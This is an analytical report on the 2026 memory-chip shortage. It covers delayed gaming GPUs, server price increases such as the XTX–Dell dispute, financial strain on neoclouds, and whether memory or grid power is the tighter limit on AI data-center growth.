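Huawei said in September 2025 that its next chips would use HBM of its own design. It planned to release the Ascend 950DT at the end of 2026 with 144 GB of memory, half of Rubin's capacity, and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, about a fifth of Rubin's. Huawei would need nearly five of these chips to match one Rubin on work limited by memory bandwidth.

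The worldwide shortage makes CXMT's choice between HBM and ordinary DRAM harder. Ordinary DRAM is so expensive that a wafer of DDR5 brings in a lot of money, with none of the losses from stacking. This helps explain why TechInsights expects CXMT to expand mainly in ordinary DRAM. The Chinese government may press the company to make HBM anyway, but each wafer moved to HBM would reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM for Chinese makers of servers, phones and PCs, who already pay the high world price.

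## Which new GPUs may slip to 2028?

The GPUs that may slip to 2028 are graphics cards for gaming PCs. In September 2026, two well-known leakers wrote that Nvidia's next gaming family, the RTX 60 series, would not arrive until 2028. One of them said the same about most of AMD's next family, which is based on the RDNA 5 graphics design. The reports do not concern data-center accelerators. Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X were already shipping, and both companies still plan new accelerators for 2027.

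Nvidia's RTX 60 gaming cards are easy to confuse with its Rubin data center racks because both belong to the Rubin generation. The gaming cards can be late even while the racks are running in data centers. Some news sites also call the gaming series "RTX 6000", which is close to the name of the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that Nvidia already sells.

### Where the dates come from

Around September 16, an anonymous leaker called Kepler_L2 posted on the AnandTech forums that nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's next gaming cards would launch in 2028 because AI accelerators were taking up available capacity. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028*, the only exception was an AMD chip called AT2, still due in 2027. Kepler_L2, who is known mainly for information about AMD, also dismissed a claim by the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead that Nvidia's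 RTX 60 series would launch in the first half of 2027.

On September 21, kopite7kimi, a leaker who has often revealed Nvidia products months early, wrote that the RTX 60 chips would now come out in 2028. TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 6000 GPUs rumored for 2028, not next year* quotes the post as saying this "means they have postponed again". The leaker had earlier expected the chips in the second half of 2027.

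Expected launch dates had been slipping since the summer. In June, the companies that build AMD's cards reportedly expected RDNA 5 gaming GPUs in late 2027 (Nasir, 2026, *AMD's RDNA 5 gaming GPUs are coming late next year*). In the autumn, Kepler_L2 reportedly said that AMD might hold RDNA 5 until late 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Sorry Radeon Fans, AMD May Hold RDNA 5 Until Late 2027*) and that RDNA 5+ would arrive in 2029 with the Zen 7 "Grimlock" APUs (Schroth, 2026, *RDNA 5+ Reportedly Arrives in 2029 With AMD’s Zen 7 “Grimlock” APUs*).

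| When | Who | RTX 60 | RDNA 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | AMD's board partners | Second half of 2027 | Second half of 2027, or early 2028 |
| September | Moore's Law Is Dead | First half of 2027 | |
| September | Kepler_L2 | 2028 | AT2 in 2027, the rest in 2028 |
| September | kopite7kimi | 2028 | |
| October | Kepler_L2 | | First launch in June 2027 at the earliest, probably later that year |
| November | Kepler_L2 | | A revised version in mainstream laptop chips in 2029 |

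The launch date Kepler_L2 gave in October looks earlier than the one from September, but the two are compatible if AT2 launches first and the other cards follow in 2028.

Dozens of articles repeated the 2028 date, but most go back to these two posts. The fact that kopite7kimi gave up an earlier forecast is some evidence for the date. But the change came only days after Kepler_L2's post, and the two may hear from the same suppliers. A leaker can also be right about a plan that the company later changes.

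Neither company has announced a release date for these cards, so neither has officially delayed them. Nvidia has not announced a gaming version of Rubin, as 3DM's *英伟达RTX 60系列最新曝料* (2026) notes. In its November results, Nvidia said its roadmap was on track, but it said so alongside news of data-center shipments and gave no date for gaming cards.

Nvidia's gaming GPU generations usually launch about 26 months apart. The RTX 50 series launched in January 2025, so its successor would normally arrive around March 2027. TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* calculates a gap of 41 to 47 months for a launch in the second half of 2028. But the leakers named only the year, and a January 2028 launch would make the gap three years. GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* describes the gap as the longest in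 20 years.

### The RTX 50 Super cards

The evidence that the memory shortage is delaying gaming cards is much stronger for the RTX 50 Super series, a planned upgrade that adds memory to the current generation. The RTX 5080 has 16 GB of memory in eight 2 GB GDDR7 chips. Replacing them with 3 GB chips would raise the total to 24 GB without adding any connections to the processor.

By July, Nvidia had reportedly delivered the processors for the Super cards to its board partners. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* reported that Nvidia told one partner that already had a finished card not to release it. The obstacle was the price of the 3 GB memory chips. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs* (Khan, 2026) put the price at $60–70 each, and *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) reported that they cost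 two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips.

Together, these figures put a 2 GB chip at $20–35. Eight of them cost $160–280, while eight 3 GB chips cost $480–560. The extra 8 GB would add roughly $240–370 to the cost of a card that launched at $999, before supply-chain margins.

In the autumn, a Chinese supply-chain forum suggested that a 24 GB RTX 5080 would replace the 16 GB model in January 2027. According to a report days later, Nvidia had not sent its partners the design kits they needed to build it. By November 11, Nvidia had reportedly scrapped the card because GDDR7 was too expensive and gone back to the 16 GB model (Lilly, 2026, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?*). Lilly's report covers only the RTX 5080, so Nvidia could still release other Super cards.

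Nvidia also seems to have delayed or cancelled a cheaper card, a 9 GB version of the RTX 5050, according to Khan's (2026) June report, *NVIDIA Reportedly Kills RTX 5050 9 GB Before Launch*. The card's memory almost certainly consists of three 3 GB chips. Buyers can instead get the RTX 3060, a 2021 design with 12 GB of an older kind of memory.

### Why GDDR7 is expensive

GDDR7 comes from the same limited supply of DRAM wafers as HBM and server memory, and cloud companies have reserved much of that supply years ahead. Gaming card makers have to pay as much for GDDR7 as memory manufacturers could earn by using the wafers for other memory, and their customers can keep their old cards instead of buying new ones.

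The reported prices fit this explanation. At $60–70, a 3 GB chip costs $20–23 per gigabyte, about the same as the $21 that Pritchard's figures imply for DDR5 in US shops. At July's prices, GDDR7 therefore probably earns a memory maker more per wafer than HBM4, just as DDR5 does, and the problem is finding enough gamers who will pay for it. (GDDR7 probably needs somewhat more silicon than DDR5, which would narrow the gap with HBM4.)

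Memory costs explain little of the price increase for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card. It launched at $1,999, and by September it often cost $7,000–9,000, according to TechSpot. Its 32 GB of memory, in 2 GB chips, would cost $320–560 at the July prices. Even if the memory had been free at launch, it would account for only about a tenth of the increase.

Demand from AI companies is a more likely cause. 3DM also carried a report in September that AI companies were buying RTX 5090s in bulk to build servers. When companies can make money by using a card in a server, its price no longer depends on what gamers can afford.

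### Memory or profit?

It is unclear from the leaks why the next generation is late. TechSpot first reported that the leaker Kepler_L2 blamed accelerators for using up capacity, which could mean processor wafers, memory or both. Five days later, the site reported that the leaker blamed the memory shortage. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) instead emphasized Nvidia's focus on data-center products.

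Comparing what Nvidia's products earn from each scarce input suggests that profit matters more. The table divides Bernstein's price estimate for a Rubin rack by its 72 GPUs. It counts each gigabyte of HBM as three because HBM needs extra silicon, and includes the CPUs' LPDDR5X at full capacity.

| | Rubin, with its share of the rack | RTX 5090 at launch price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $126,000 | $1,999 |
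| Large processor dies | 2 | 1 |
| Price per die | $63,000 | $1,999 |
| DRAM, in gigabytes of ordinary DRAM | 1,614 GB | 32 GB |
| Price per gigabyte | $78 | $62 |

The RTX 5090's die is nearly as large as one of Rubin's. Rubin brings in about 32 times as much money per die, but only about 25 percent more per gigabyte of DRAM. The comparison is crude because the rack price also covers CPUs and networking, and retailers and board makers take part of the gaming card's price, but no plausible correction would close the 32-fold gap.

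A shortage of advanced processor wafers gives Nvidia a very strong reason to neglect gaming cards if the RTX 60 chips need the same TSMC production lines as Rubin. Nvidia has not said whether they do. A DRAM shortage alone would give it a fairly weak reason. Nvidia's design engineers are also more valuable working on accelerators.

Gaming is now too small to change Nvidia's results much. Blackwood puts revenue outside the data-center business at about $8.2 billion in the quarter to October, or 7 percent of the total. A new generation of gaming GPUs that raised this revenue by half would add less than 4 percent to Nvidia's total revenue. Data-center revenue grew by more than $18 billion in that quarter.

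Memory can still affect the timing. A card launched in 2027 would need GDDR7 in the year SK Hynix expects the shortage to be worst, while waiting until 2028 gives new memory factories time to open. Memory supply could also explain the exception for AT2. The rumored AT2 card has 12 GB on a 192-bit memory bus, which means six of the cheaper 2 GB chips, while the largest RDNA 5 card has 32 GB, according to leaks. But AT2 is also a smaller processor, so launching it first would make sense if processor wafers were the main problem.

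Design problems are a less likely cause of delay for AMD. Sony's PlayStation 6 and Microsoft's next console will both use RDNA 5 graphics, as Harper notes, so AMD has to finish the design even if it sells few desktop cards.

Memory prices probably stopped the RTX 50 Super, whose processors were already finished. The RTX 60 series would probably have slipped somewhat even if GDDR7 had been cheap, because accelerators are more profitable.

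### What a gaming delay means for AI

A late RTX 60 series would, if anything, leave slightly more DRAM for AI accelerators. A million RTX 5080s contain 16 million GB of GDDR7. The wafers used for that memory could instead yield about 5.3 million GB of HBM, enough for about 18,500 Rubin GPUs, or a little under half of Nvidia's 40,000-GPU reference site. Memory makers would also have to stack and test that HBM. Gaming cards don't use the advanced packaging that accelerators need, so building fewer of them would not free up any packaging capacity.

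Researchers, hobbyists and small companies that run AI models on their own machines lose the most. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 15 GB. That leaves 1 GB on a 16 GB RTX 5080 for the KV cache and everything else, while the scrapped 24 GB version would have left 9 GB. Llama-3-70B needs 35 GB in the same format, which is slightly too much for an RTX 5090 but fits easily in the 96 GB of GDDR7 on an RTX Pro 6000. At the July prices, the memory for that card would cost about $2,000, which is easier to absorb in a professional product.

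Gaming cards are a poor replacement for accelerators in large AI systems. The RTX 5090 has 1.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, less than a tenth of Rubin's, and no NVLink connection for splitting a big model across many cards. Companies that buy it for servers are probably running smaller models or cannot get accelerators.

Workstation cards may also be late, because they usually share their processors with gaming cards. Kepler_L2's October comment answered a question about an AMD rival to Nvidia's RTX Pro series, according to TweakPC's *AMDs nächste Radeon-Generation lässt bis Juni 2027 auf sich warten?*. If both kinds of card are delayed, small AI users will compete with gamers for designs from 2025 for another year or more, or rent accelerators from a cloud company.

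## Which data-center projects has the memory shortage delayed?

No company appears to have publicly named a data center that opened late because of the memory shortage. Intel's chief executive has said that the shortage is delaying projects, but he didn't identify any. The best-documented effect is on price. Server makers have asked customers to pay more for equipment they had already ordered. Some delays may well be unannounced, since cloud companies gain little by telling investors about them.

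### What Lip-Bu Tan said

Tan spoke on September 15, 2026, at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, California, in an onstage interview that Intel (2026) had announced. Asked which problems he hoped new AI infrastructure companies would solve, he began with memory. According to IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武* (2026), which relays a Seoul Economic Daily report, he said that production capacity was very limited, that many projects had been postponed because they could not get enough memory, and that prices had risen to five to seven times their earlier level.

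황 (2026), in *립부 탄 인텔 CEO "내년 메모리 품귀 더 심해진다"*, gives much the same account but says "some" projects instead of "many". The Chinese version came by way of Korean, so the difference probably means little.

Neither report quotes Tan mentioning HBM or construction. 황 mentions HBM only when explaining, without quoting Tan, why demand is growing. In the IT之家 version, Tan next says that makers of cheaper phones and laptops are having trouble getting memory, so some of the delayed projects may not be data centers. His remarks are therefore weak evidence that an HBM shortage is delaying data-center construction.

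His price figure, at least, fits other evidence. *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* (刘, 2026) cites TrendForce data showing that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and a forecast that they would rise by about another 270 percent in 2026. Together, these increases would make prices about six times as high as in mid-2025 (1.64 × 3.7).

Tan is in a good position to hear about delays because Intel sells CPUs to most of the large server makers. Bass reports in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* that Tan's February prediction of no relief until 2028 came from two of the main memory companies. In September, Tan added that 2027 could be worse than 2026, Fan (2026) reports in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*.

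But Intel has several reasons to talk about memory. The shortage gives it an explanation for weak PC sales, which fell 5 percent in the third quarter and which it expects to fall another 20 percent in the fourth, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. Intel is also marketing alternatives to HBM. Miami Herald's *Intel's new AI chip skips the costly memory Nvidia relies on* describes an accelerator without HBM, and Liang's *Can ZAM replace HBM?* reports that Intel and the Japanese investor SoftBank are promoting a different memory design. Nvidia, which depends on HBM more than any other company, is both a large Intel shareholder and a competitor.

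Intel's delivery problems in servers have causes other than the memory shortage. On the October earnings call, Tan blamed manufacturing yields, a shortage of the substrates that chips are mounted on, and an explosion at a factory in Israel that killed two workers. A data center waiting for Intel CPUs could therefore be late even with all the memory it needs.

### Late buildings and empty buildings

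A memory shortage does little to delay the construction of a data center, because the building needs steel, transformers and cooling equipment but hardly any DRAM, and the servers go in near the end. It can delay construction indirectly if the owner learns that the servers will be late and chooses to slow the work to save money.

The available figures don't suggest that many buildings are late, whatever the cause. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, ridiculed the claim that half of the data centers planned for 2026 had fallen behind. Over six months, its forecast of how much North American capacity would be ready by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites where they rent space. SemiAnalysis sells this data, so it has a reason to defend it. The forecast is also of little use for judging server delays,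 because a site can have its power and cooling ready on time and still lack servers.

A memory shortage is more likely to leave a finished building waiting for servers than to delay construction. Informa's *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot February 2026* (2026) raised the concern that a lack of memory would disrupt server manufacturing and keep the industry from completing projects already under way. It predicted that servers would suffer less than PCs and phones because suppliers were serving them first. PC sales have since fallen, which suggests that the report was right about which products would be hit hardest.

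Deloitte's *AI infrastructure demand is booming* puts production lead times for the scarcest CPUs, GPUs and memory chips at 4 to 13 months. If an operator orders servers nine months before a building is due to open and one component takes 13 months, the building will stand empty for at least four months. Ordering earlier would avoid this, but the operator would have to commit billions of dollars before knowing exactly when the site will have power.

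Leaving a 100-megawatt data center without servers would waste about $19 million of the value of its building, power and cooling equipment each month, on top of the income the site would have earned. This estimate is based on Nvidia's reference site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At the $126,000 per GPU implied by Bernstein's estimate, the racks cost about $5 billion. According to Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of an AI data center, so the building, power and cooling equipment would cost another $3.4 billion. The monthly figure assumes that these last 15 years on average.

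Order backlogs show that customers are waiting, but not that their orders are late. 刘 reports that Dell had $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders at the end of its second fiscal quarter, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had $6.8 billion at the end of its third. Dell received $60.9 billion of those orders in the second quarter alone. A company that takes orders at this rate will have a large backlog even if it ships everything on the agreed date.

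Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, said that supply rather than demand now limits the company's AI server business. Lenovo says it has more than 530 billion yuan (about $75 billion) in potential orders, and how much of that becomes sales depends on whether it can get key components. His statement is stronger evidence than the backlogs because Lenovo assembles servers, but he spoke of components in general, which would include GPUs and CPUs as well as memory.

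Some industry analysts think the shortage is mainly changing how operators plan. In *The RAM Shortage Is a Transition, Not a Breakdown*, DC Byte expects the shortage to affect the order in which operators install equipment and how well they can use a site once it is running. A site with too little memory might open on schedule with some halls empty, and its owner would probably still announce it as open.

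### XTX and Dell

The best-documented case involves XTX Markets, a British trading firm building a data center in Kajaani, Finland. XTX agreed to buy 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million. According to 刘, XTX paid about $5 million extra to lock in the price. Dell later asked for another $62–70 million, citing the cost of components, and XTX sued in Ireland.

Dell says it can't absorb tens of millions of dollars in additional costs alone. XTX says it paid $5 million for protection against exactly this. XTX placed the disputed $70 million in escrow, and Dell kept delivering. The commercial division of Ireland's High Court agreed to hear the case quickly and scheduled it for December 2026.

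XTX's data center got its servers after the order was repriced, but a customer without $70 million to set aside could easily have lost them. Faisal (2026), in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, summarizes a Financial Times report that server makers are telling buyers with fixed-price orders to pay more when the equipment is ready to ship or risk losing it. A buyer who can't pay the increase faces a delayed or cancelled project.

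The same report says that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro have asked for up to 45 percent more on some orders. ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026) notes that the demands sometimes come months after an agreement was reached, and that memory accounts for much of the increase. None of the four companies had commented publicly when 刘 wrote about the demands on November 24. Many customers seem to accept them. According to the headline of Ferreira's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026), financial firms still pay because "the compute is valuable".

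Suppliers' standard contracts often let them change an order after accepting it. Dell's terms of November 13 let it raise the price of an accepted order, or cancel the order, at any time before shipping if materials become scarce or more expensive. Lenovo's terms let it change the price even after the customer has paid. A separately negotiated agreement overrides either company's standard terms, and the biggest customers are the most likely to have one.

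In February, HPE cut how long some server quotes stay valid from 30 days to 14 and reserved the right to change prices until shipment. In June it restored the 30 days for orders through its resellers, and in August it promised not to reprice such orders after confirming them if they were worth less than $1 million. Memory prices were still rising, but HPE said its customers and partners needed more certainty. The August promise doesn't cover AI clusters, which cost far more than $1 million.

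Server makers reprice because if they fix a selling price in March and buy the memory in September, they bear the whole increase in memory costs. Executives at four of the five hardware companies that Deloitte studied said memory costs were reducing their margins or might soon do so. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors in May that it felt as if the company was changing its prices every day, according to CIO Dive.

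### What a fixed budget buys

The number of servers a buyer can afford follows from a simple formula:

Servers = budget ÷ (old price × (1 + price increase))

XTX's original price was about $327,000 per server. If it had refused to spend more than $549 million, it would have received fewer servers. The table also applies other reported price increases to the same order. Nvidia's customers have learned that systems shipped from early 2027 will cost over 15 percent more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes that increase to memory.

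| Price increase | Where the figure comes from | Servers for $549 million | Servers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | Dell's demand, low end | 1,509 | 171 |
| 12.8% | Dell's demand, high end | 1,490 | 190 |
| 15% | Nvidia systems from early 2027 | 1,460 | 220 |
| 25% | Increases after signing, low end | 1,344 | 336 |
| 45% | Increases after signing, high end | 1,158 | 522 |

If server prices rise 45 percent, a fixed server budget buys 31 percent fewer servers. A company that hasn't started building loses less, because it can shrink the whole project. If servers make up 60 percent of the cost, a 15 percent increase in their price makes the data center 9 percent more expensive, so the same total budget pays for one about 8 percent smaller. With the same price increase, a company that has already finished the building gets 13 percent fewer servers and has to leave some of the space unused.

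How much a server's price rises depends on how much memory it contains:

Increase in server price = memory's share of the old price × increase in memory prices

This formula assumes that the server maker passes on only its extra cost. JPMorgan estimates that memory prices have risen over 400 percent since early 2024. A 400 percent increase would triple the price of a server if memory made up half of its old price, and raise it by 24 percent if memory made up only 6 percent.

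One person familiar with the market gave the Financial Times similar figures, saying that GPU servers had become at least 20–30 percent more expensive and that the price of CPU nodes, which are servers without GPUs, had at least tripled. The GPUs in an AI server cost so much that even a very large rise in memory prices has a modest effect on the total. But an AI data center also needs CPU nodes to store data and run the programs that AI agents use.

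### How much of AI spending goes to memory?

Estimates of memory's share of AI spending differ a lot. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted that about 30 percent of the large technology companies' capital spending in 2026 would go to memory, according to Longport. TrendForce's August forecast for the large cloud companies was 47 percent. TrendForce counts NAND flash as well as DRAM and made its forecast after months of steep price increases, but these may not explain the whole difference.

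Analysts have to estimate the share because cloud companies buy much of their memory inside other products. A company that orders a Rubin rack pays Nvidia one price for the processors, the HBM and everything else. A low estimate may leave out some of this indirect spending, and a high one may include Nvidia's profit on the memory.

Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, according to *AI memory crunch sends storage stocks higher*. If Meta spends the midpoint of the new range, memory would cost it about $41 billion by Patel's estimate and $63 billion by TrendForce's. Mark Zuckerberg said most of the increase came from higher component costs, "particularly memory pricing". Finance chief Susan Li also mentioned the cost of data centers for future years.

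If component costs made up more than half of the $10 billion increase, Meta was planning to pay over $5 billion more for equipment it already intended to buy. It made this forecast earlier in the year, so the final figure may be higher. Meta evidently preferred to spend more rather than buy fewer servers, which helps explain why hyperscalers have announced so few shortage-related delays. They can outbid other buyers, who then face the delays instead.

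Amazon sees an advantage in the shortage. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's spring earnings call that the cost of memory had "skyrocketed" and that supply had not kept up with demand. According to Network World's *Memory shortage and cost surge push enterprises toward the cloud* (2026), he also said this was pushing companies that run their own servers to move to the cloud. Amazon earns money when they do, so Jassy had reason to emphasize the trend. But it makes sense that a company unable to buy 100 servers at a reasonable price would rent them instead.

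### Less memory in ordinary servers

Companies that buy ordinary servers can save money by ordering them with less memory. AMD's *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026* says that in 2024 and early 2025 many businesses routinely bought more memory than they needed, because the extra cost hardly mattered. At the US retail price of about $21 per gigabyte for DDR5, a server with 1,024 GB now contains about $21,600 of memory. Halving it saves $10,800. (Server modules are not the same as the PC kits behind that price, so this is only a rough figure.)

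Halving a server's memory doesn't hurt a business that never used the second half, but a cloud company may lose a lot of revenue. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, each with a share of a server's cores and memory. Suppose a server has 128 processor cores and customers want machines with 8 GB per core. The company needs 1,024 GB to rent out every core. If the server has only 512 GB, the company can rent out 64 cores, and the other 64 earn nothing unless it finds customers who need less memory.

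AMD sells server CPUs, so it would rather customers buy servers with less memory than delay buying them. Neither AMD nor the server makers say how much less memory a typical new server has. The clearest example of a cut is still Nvidia's reported decision to halve the memory paired with its Vera CPUs.

The Global Electronics Association, an industry group quoted by CIO Dive, said memory makers were cutting output of ordinary server memory. That describes early 2026 better than the autumn, when SK Hynix was shipping much more server DDR5. Small buyers may still get little of the extra supply.

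### Cloud companies without supply contracts

The shortage is most dangerous for neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that borrow money to buy GPUs and rent them out, often to AI developers. Most are too small to get a long-term agreement with a memory maker, so they depend on whatever memory their server suppliers can get. The best-known ones, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, got Rubin racks early, probably because Nvidia wanted them as customers.

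Payment terms have become much stricter. Lenovo's finance chief, 郑孝明, told 刘 that some customers who used to ask for 30 days to pay now offer to pay in full upfront to secure their servers. Lenovo extends credit to the large internet companies, but it requires some neoclouds to pay in advance or keeps ownership of the GPUs until they pay. In other cases it brings in a lender to finance the purchase.

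Lenovo has to buy its own memory early and at high prices, so it needs the cash. 郑 said customers would gladly queue for two years, but Lenovo can no longer sign two-year contracts. A neocloud that wants to plan a building around a delivery date therefore can't fix the price of servers it won't receive until 2028.

A neocloud may agree on its rental income before its server costs are final. Suppose it orders $100 million of servers and has already agreed to rent them out for five years, for $26 million a year after running costs. Leaving out interest, it recovers its money in 3.8 years and earns $30 million by the end of the contract. If the server maker then raises the price by 25 percent, the neocloud needs 4.8 years to recover its money and earns only $5 million. If the increase is 45 percent, it loses $15 million. Interest on the loan would make each result worse, so a lender might refuse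 to finance the extra cost.

The shortage helps a neocloud that received its servers before prices rose. New competitors now have to pay more for the same equipment, so the neocloud can charge more when a rental contract comes up for renewal.

If the shortage is delaying many projects, they are probably at companies like these. A neocloud that can't afford a higher price has to wait, find another lender or order fewer servers, and a private company doesn't have to disclose which it chose. Some of Tan's unnamed projects could well belong to such companies.

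## Is memory or electricity the tighter limit?

For the largest cloud companies, electricity is the tighter limit. In October 2026, leaked documents showed that Amazon was keeping new Nvidia racks in warehouses because some of its data centers lacked the power to run them. Smaller companies are more likely to have a powered building but no contract guaranteeing them servers. The memory and electricity shortages are both holding back AI computing, but mostly at different sites.

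### How a large site gets its power

A developer first applies to the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. Engineers then study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can carry the extra load. If they can't, the utility has to upgrade the network. The site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Once all this is in place and tested, the utility switches the site on.

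Waits for a grid connection have grown to 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Building a large data center typically takes 12–18 months. A company that applied in one of those areas today would get power between 2033 and 2036, several years after 2030, the latest date in the memory makers' forecasts. Sites that open in 2027 therefore depend mostly on applications filed years ago or on ways around the queue.

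Waiting for electrical equipment adds further delays. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, gives lead times of 128–144 weeks for power transformers and 45–80 weeks for switchgear. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years. One transformer part, a bushing for the switch that adjusts the voltage, takes three to five years to get. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in September 2025, but it is not expected to open until 2028.

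In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of the requested power. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect that 311 GW of the data-center requests will never be built. The remaining 46 GW or so would still equal more than half of the record demand. Texas now requires applicants to prove that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000 for the study of their request, which has slowed speculative requests.

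The older data-center regions have less room to grow. According to Introl, the amount under construction fell in 2025 by 29 percent in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, and by 15 percent in Hillsboro, Oregon. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026), citing figures from the property firm CBRE, reports that the amount under construction across North America was nearly 6 percent lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. Only 1.4 percent of the space was vacant, a record low, so weak demand did not cause the decline.

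### Generating power on site

Builders who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. The research firm Sightline Climate found in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) that sites with their own power, alone or combined with a grid connection, made up less than 10 percent of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, because a few of them are huge campuses. Only 3 percent of the sites due in 2026 will rely entirely on their own power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

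Developers have had trouble arranging power for a New Mexico campus that Oracle plans to use. They wanted to run it on two groups of gas turbines, each just small enough to avoid the stricter permit for major polluters. State regulators calculated that the turbines could emit far more than the applications said. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas, and the site has no pipeline. The state refused to let a proposed pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review.

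Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, the servers could arrive more than a year late without delaying the opening.

### How many projects are late?

The most widely quoted count, Sightline's from February 2026, covers 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 GW. About 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and Sightline expected 30–50 percent of the 16 GW to be late. Sightline Climate (2026) gave this range for the whole world, though many news articles applied it to the United States.

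The range is partly a judgment based on the previous year, when 26 percent of expected capacity was delayed. Taken literally, Sightline's construction figures imply that 11 of the 16 GW, or 69 percent, would be late, because a site that had no visible work in February and needs at least 12 months can't open by December. The range is lower, presumably because Sightline allowed for construction it had not seen.

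*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a count that the energy intelligence firm Currence published in July. The count's number of projects, gigawatts and 30–50 percent range all match Sightline's, so it adds no new evidence. The investment bank Jefferies estimated in June that builders had started only half of the US capacity planned for 2026, according to ServerNews.

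SemiAnalysis, whose own forecasts barely moved in the first half of 2026, disputes Sightline's count. It says that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves, and that many of the "late" projects never had a realistic date. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Sightline's Olivia Wang partly agrees. She told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers.

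None of these counts separates power from other causes. Sightline groups power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months but took 10 or 11. Suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took longer than expected to install, but neither the grid nor memory caused the delay.

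Counting late projects also understates the effect of a power shortage. A developer who can't get power before 2030 will schedule the site for 2030, and the site will count as on time if it opens then. Morgan Stanley avoids this problem by comparing the power available to US data centers with the power needed for the chips it expects to be sold. It finds a shortfall of about a third through 2028, according to Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*.

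By that estimate, memory would become the tighter limit for the country as a whole only if it held chip sales below two-thirds of the bank's forecast. The forecast probably already allows for some memory shortage, but it could still turn out too high.

### How separate delays combine

A data center can start work when the last of its inputs arrives:

Opening date = latest of (building ready, power on, servers installed)

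The table shows three sites that have finished buildings and expected their power and servers on the same day.

| Power late by | Servers late by | Site opens late by | Time saved if servers arrive on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | None |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Not late | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The same memory delay doesn't set back the first site at all, but it sets back the third by half a year. Adding up every reported delay therefore overstates the total.

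Even so, depending on two uncertain inputs causes longer delays than depending on one. Suppose power and servers are each equally likely to be on time or 12 months late, and neither affects the other. Each is six months late on average, but both are on time at only a quarter of sites, so the average site opens nine months late. Ending the memory shortage would cut that to six months, a saving of only half the average server delay.

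Delays can also add up if a company does tasks in sequence when it could do them at the same time, for example by waiting for a firm power date before ordering servers.

Amazon has chosen to order racks early. It used to pay for them once they were installed, but under a process it calls Early Rack Receipt, it now takes ownership before they reach the data center. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) cites internal emails, obtained by Business Insider, which show that Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion every month after that. Amazon put some racks in warehouses because their destinations had floor space but not enough power. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks could be installed. An Amazon spokesperson called storing racks near their sites "best business practice".

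Storing racks can cost less than waiting to buy them. If a rack loses its value evenly over five years and Amazon's cost of capital is 5 percent a year, each $3 billion batch costs about $63 million for every month it sits in a warehouse. Nvidia's 15 percent price increase for systems shipped from early 2027 would add $450 million to the same batch, so buying early saves money if the racks are stored for less than about seven months.

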